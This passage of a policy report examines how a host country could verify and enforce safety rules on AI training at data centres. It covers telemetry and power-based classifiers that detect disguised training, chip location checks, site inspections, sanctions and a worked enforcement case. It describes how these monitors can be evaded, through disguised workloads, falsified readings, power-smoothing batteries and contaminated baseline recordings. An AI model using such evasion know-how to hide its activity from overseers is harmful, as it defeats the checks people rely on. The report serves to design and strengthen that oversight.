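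An operator also has a commercial reason to accept what its largest customer reports. If the operator and the developer belong to the same company, as at Google, the company is checking itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes applying the same rules to internal use. That would keep internal use from being exempt, but the records still wouldn't be independent, so the host state would need its own measurements.

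### Experiments on recognising training

Several research groups have tried to tell training from inference without reading the customer's code. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. They collected these once a second from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier to recognise training. Over five rounds, they also disguised training and improved the classifier in response.

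Those readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a way to avoid this, in which the researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing, and 680 recordings of disguised training. Training was recognisable mainly by the step in which the chip updates the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

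Both classifiers learned from examples of training, and both did worse on some disguises absent from those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work that the operator had declared, and the monitor raised an alarm at anything different. This method depends on a complete and honest recording. If part of the recording leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can expose this fault by testing the monitor on known training. That check can fail if the operator secretly ran training during the recording, because the monitor may still detect ordinary training while missing training hidden beside inference.

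A government would rather install one power meter for the whole building than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls rhythmically. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests keep changing. The researchers' software tracks the training rhythm even when it drifts.

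| Study | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari, built-in readings | 98.2% accuracy; 3% of other work wrongly flagged | 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48% to 88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson, comparison with declared work | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within 3 seconds |
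| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site meter | At least 96% caught in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 87% of the hardest runs caught within a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

Disguising training also slows it, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In the site-meter study, the most effective disguise needed 93% more computing to train a small model to the same standard. A developer would be unlikely to accept such losses to avoid a report costing $1 million a year, but it might accept them to avoid a test it expected to fail.

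Even a low rate of false alarms matters at a large site. Suppose the imagined site runs 1,000 large jobs in a year and 20 of them are training. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of the other 980 would produce about 29 false alarms, more than the number of training runs. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours came from one chip. If every chip at the site had its own monitor with the same error rate, the agency would get about 8,000 false alarms an hour. It would have to combine readings from many chips or monitor only a small sample. In either case, an alarm should lead to questions and not directly to a penalty.

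None of the four methods is ready to support a sanction by itself. Built-in readings are the closest to being usable, at least where the host trusts the operator and only the customer might cheat. Protecting the readings from a dishonest operator would require tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't exist yet. The two probe studies used a single chip, and Kimpson's AI model had only 168 million parameters.

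The site meter has not yet been tested at a real data centre. It would need to take at least two readings a second, while an ordinary billing meter may record one total every half-hour. Other machinery with a regular cycle could trigger false alarms, as could training runs too small to require a report. A large battery between the grid and the chips could also smooth out the power fluctuations that the meter is meant to detect. Grid companies have good reasons to want such batteries, because swings in AI load threaten the network, so a host's electricity rules could unintentionally hide training from its safety agency. A second meter on the computers' side of the battery would solve this problem.

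Another approach is to record what leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a device that would sit on every data cable between a site and the outside world. It would give inspectors a fingerprint of all the traffic but not the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick records at random and have a secure facility re-run the work behind them. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The researchers have not built the device, but they expect a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to take a finished model out over the network, but it wouldn't stop a hidden run.

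### Chip locations and visits to the site

Chip location checks are further along because the United States wants to use them to stop chip smuggling. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald report a basic prototype on the H100 and put the cost at less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a lower estimate of under $1 million over several years, including setup and maintenance, and a chip maker could easily afford either.

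On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company will also send inspectors to check sites in person. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the tool covers 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has given no date for the requirement.

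A law could make such checks compulsory. In November, American lawmakers were considering adding the proposed Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the act's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the act's sponsors that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

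A host state gains less from location checks on chips than the United States does, because it already knows where the data centre is. The checks could still show that an operator had moved chips to an undeclared site, but they are imprecise. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses their value for enforcing export controls. Voltgrid News reports that CSET estimates their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which may not be enough to tell a site in southern Johor from one in Singapore.

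Visiting the site remains the best way to find out what equipment is there. Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspection as an established method and rate its effectiveness as high, compared with medium for video inspection. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the inventory, check a random sample of chips and confirm that the machines run. The last step would help expose replicas. A 2026 American indictment alleges that smugglers shipped real servers to China and then showed inspectors replicas with genuine-looking labels.

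Visits are expensive and can find only what is at the sites inspectors know about. International nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on facilities Iraq had declared. Whistleblowers can help reveal sites that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that their reports could still work if a developer spread its training over many small sites, where power use and building size reveal little.

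### Choosing a sanction

| Sanction | Who bears it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing the next permit | The operator or builder | No effect on a company that doesn't plan to expand |
| Fine | Whichever company broke the rule | Hard to collect from a developer with no assets in the host state |
| Loss of tax incentives | Usually the operator | Weaker once the company has received most of the benefit |
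| Suspending one customer | The developer, and the operator if it loses rent | The developer can continue elsewhere |
| Reducing the site's power | Whichever customers the operator chooses | The run can continue |
| Disconnection | Everyone at the site | Harms customers that did nothing wrong |

A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose that chance is one in two. By the earlier estimates, skipping three tests that require idle chips would save a developer about $138 million, so the fine would have to be more than $276 million. If training could continue during the tests, skipping them would save about $3 million plus the testers' fees, and a fine of $10 million might be enough. Duties that cost developers less are therefore easier to enforce as well as easier to accept.

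The legal basis for a penalty also limits its size. A statute can set large fines, but a contract can't always do the same. English courts, for example, won't enforce a contractual payment for breach that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects.

Refusing an operator's next permit is slow but fairly safe, because it interrupts nobody's service. A growing operator will want more power, another building or new chips within a few years. As with the original permit, the law has to allow officials to consider the breach when deciding on the new one. A tax incentive is easier to withdraw if its terms mention the safety condition from the start.

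Reducing a site's power supply, rather than disconnecting it, is a poor way to target a large training run, because the operator decides which computers to turn off and might well keep the run going and drop smaller customers. With H100s, the hypothetical site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days on half its normal load.

Disconnecting a data centre can stop everything running there, which is usually more than the host state wants. The site might also store a hospital's patient records or process a bank's payments. Britain's Data Centre Covenant asks sites to serve the National Health Service, which makes shared sites like this more likely. These other customers may need months to move safely, and a government that knows this will hesitate to disconnect the site. Standby generators could also keep the computers running after the grid company cut the supply, unless the order covered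 them too.

A host can avoid most of these problems by ordering the operator to suspend one customer, which stops the training run while the hospital keeps its records. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates this as highly feasible, since operators already control access to each account. A host should therefore probably reserve disconnection for an operator that refuses to obey such an order. Even then, it should give other customers time to leave, except in a real emergency.

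The company also has a right to be heard. In most legal systems, before imposing a serious penalty, the agency must explain the alleged breach, disclose enough of the evidence for the company to answer it, and consider the reply. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court quashed an order that had shut an Iranian bank out of Britain's financial markets, partly because the Treasury hadn't let the bank respond first. The government had acted because of concerns about nuclear proliferation, so even a serious security reason doesn't remove the duty.

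Officials can order a pause before hearing a challenge when waiting would defeat its purpose, but they should keep the order short and let the developer challenge it quickly. The draft demanding condition does this by limiting the pause to 72 hours unless the agency gets a court order. A full appeal can take a year or more, so the law should state whether a suspension stays in force during the appeal. If appealing automatically delays the suspension, the developer can finish its training run before the appeal is decided.

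### A missed report at the example site

Suppose a statute supports the demanding condition and lets the agency inspect the site, order suspensions and impose fines. A developer has signed the agreement and rents 60 MW of computing, or 42,000 of the 70,000 H100s. It tells the operator that the chips are for inference, then starts a training run without giving notice. At 40% utilisation, the run does about 1.45 × 10^24 operations a day. The operator sends the agency a monthly return listing its largest customers and their chip use, a duty that would need an extra clause in the draft condition.

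| Day | Who acts | What happens | Total operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Developer | Starts the run without notice | 0 |
| 30 | Operator | Sends a return showing 42,000 chips in constant use by one customer | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 33 | Agency | Finds no matching notice and gives both companies a week to explain | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| 40 | Developer | Replies that the work is inference | 5.8 × 10^25 |
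| 47 | Agency, with an outside auditor | Inspects the site and examines its records | 6.8 × 10^25 |
| 50 | Agency | Sends its evidence and proposes a suspension unless the developer gives notice and provides the model for testing within five days | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| 55 | Developer | Gives notice but refuses the test | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| 56 | Agency | Orders a suspension from day 62; the developer asks a court to block it | 8.1 × 10^25 |
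| 62 | Court, then operator | The court refuses to block the order, and the operator suspends the account | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 90 | Agency | After considering the developer's final reply, fines it $20 million and bars it from the site until it accepts a test | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| About 400 | Court | Dismisses the developer's appeal, and the sanctions become final | 9.0 × 10^25 |

The evidence on day 47 comes from several sources. The operator's records show that the chips were almost equally busy day and night, with heavy traffic between machines and very little to the outside world. A service with millions of users would normally differ in all three respects. The power meter shows a rhythm of about one cycle a second. No single item proves the case, but together they leave the developer with a lot to explain. The operator's staff can also say what the customer asked them to set up.

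The suspension costs more than the fine. Based on the Carnegie figure cited earlier, 60% of the site's computing earns about $28 million a week, so keeping it idle from day 62 to day 90 would cost around $110 million. Whether the developer or the operator bears that loss depends on the lease. An operator that expected to bear it would have a reason to check its customers more carefully, but also to keep quiet about what it found.

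The agency wins the case but gains little control over the model. The first test was due at 5 × 10^25 operations, around day 34, and the developer had gone well past that before the account closed. It could also have copied the partly trained model to another country and finished the run there. Most of the delay came at the beginning. With weekly returns, the agency could have asked its first question on about day 10. An operator that ran a classifier on every large rental might have noticed the training run on the first day and could then have stopped the supply under the condition's first clause, before the run passed the notice threshold on day 7.

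The timetable also assumes that the operator is honest and that its home government hasn't told it to ignore the order. If the operator and the developer were the same company, the return filed on day 30 might have shown nothing unusual. The agency would then depend on its own meter, a surprise visit or an employee willing to talk.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

The easiest failure to miss is that the agency receives every report on time but nobody reads or questions them. Managers can test for this by having a cooperative operator leave an obvious mistake in a report, such as a customer using more chips than the site contains, and counting the days until someone calls. Kimpson's check with known training tests the monitoring equipment in a similar way, though it may not reveal a recording that the operator contaminated. Staff who receive hundreds of false alarms a week will start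 to ignore them, so a drop in investigations is not necessarily a good sign.

The notices should also roughly match the chip rentals. If customers regularly rent tens of thousands of chips for a month and the agency receives no notice of training, either the site does only inference or someone isn't reporting. A cluster of runs just under 10^25 operations would suggest that developers are deliberately staying below the threshold, perhaps by describing one project as several. If every model passes every test for years while other countries' testers find dangerous abilities in the same models, the host has probably approved the wrong tests or the wrong testers.

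Runs may also move to another of the same operator's sites. The operator keeps the customer and most of the income, so it has little reason to object. The host's site stays just as busy running inference instead, so its power and water use might hardly change. The agency could ask the operator each year, in confidence, which customers moved large training runs out of the country and where the runs went. Little is lost if they went somewhere with the same tests, but if they went somewhere with none, the host still supplies the operator with land, power and water and no longer has any influence over the training.
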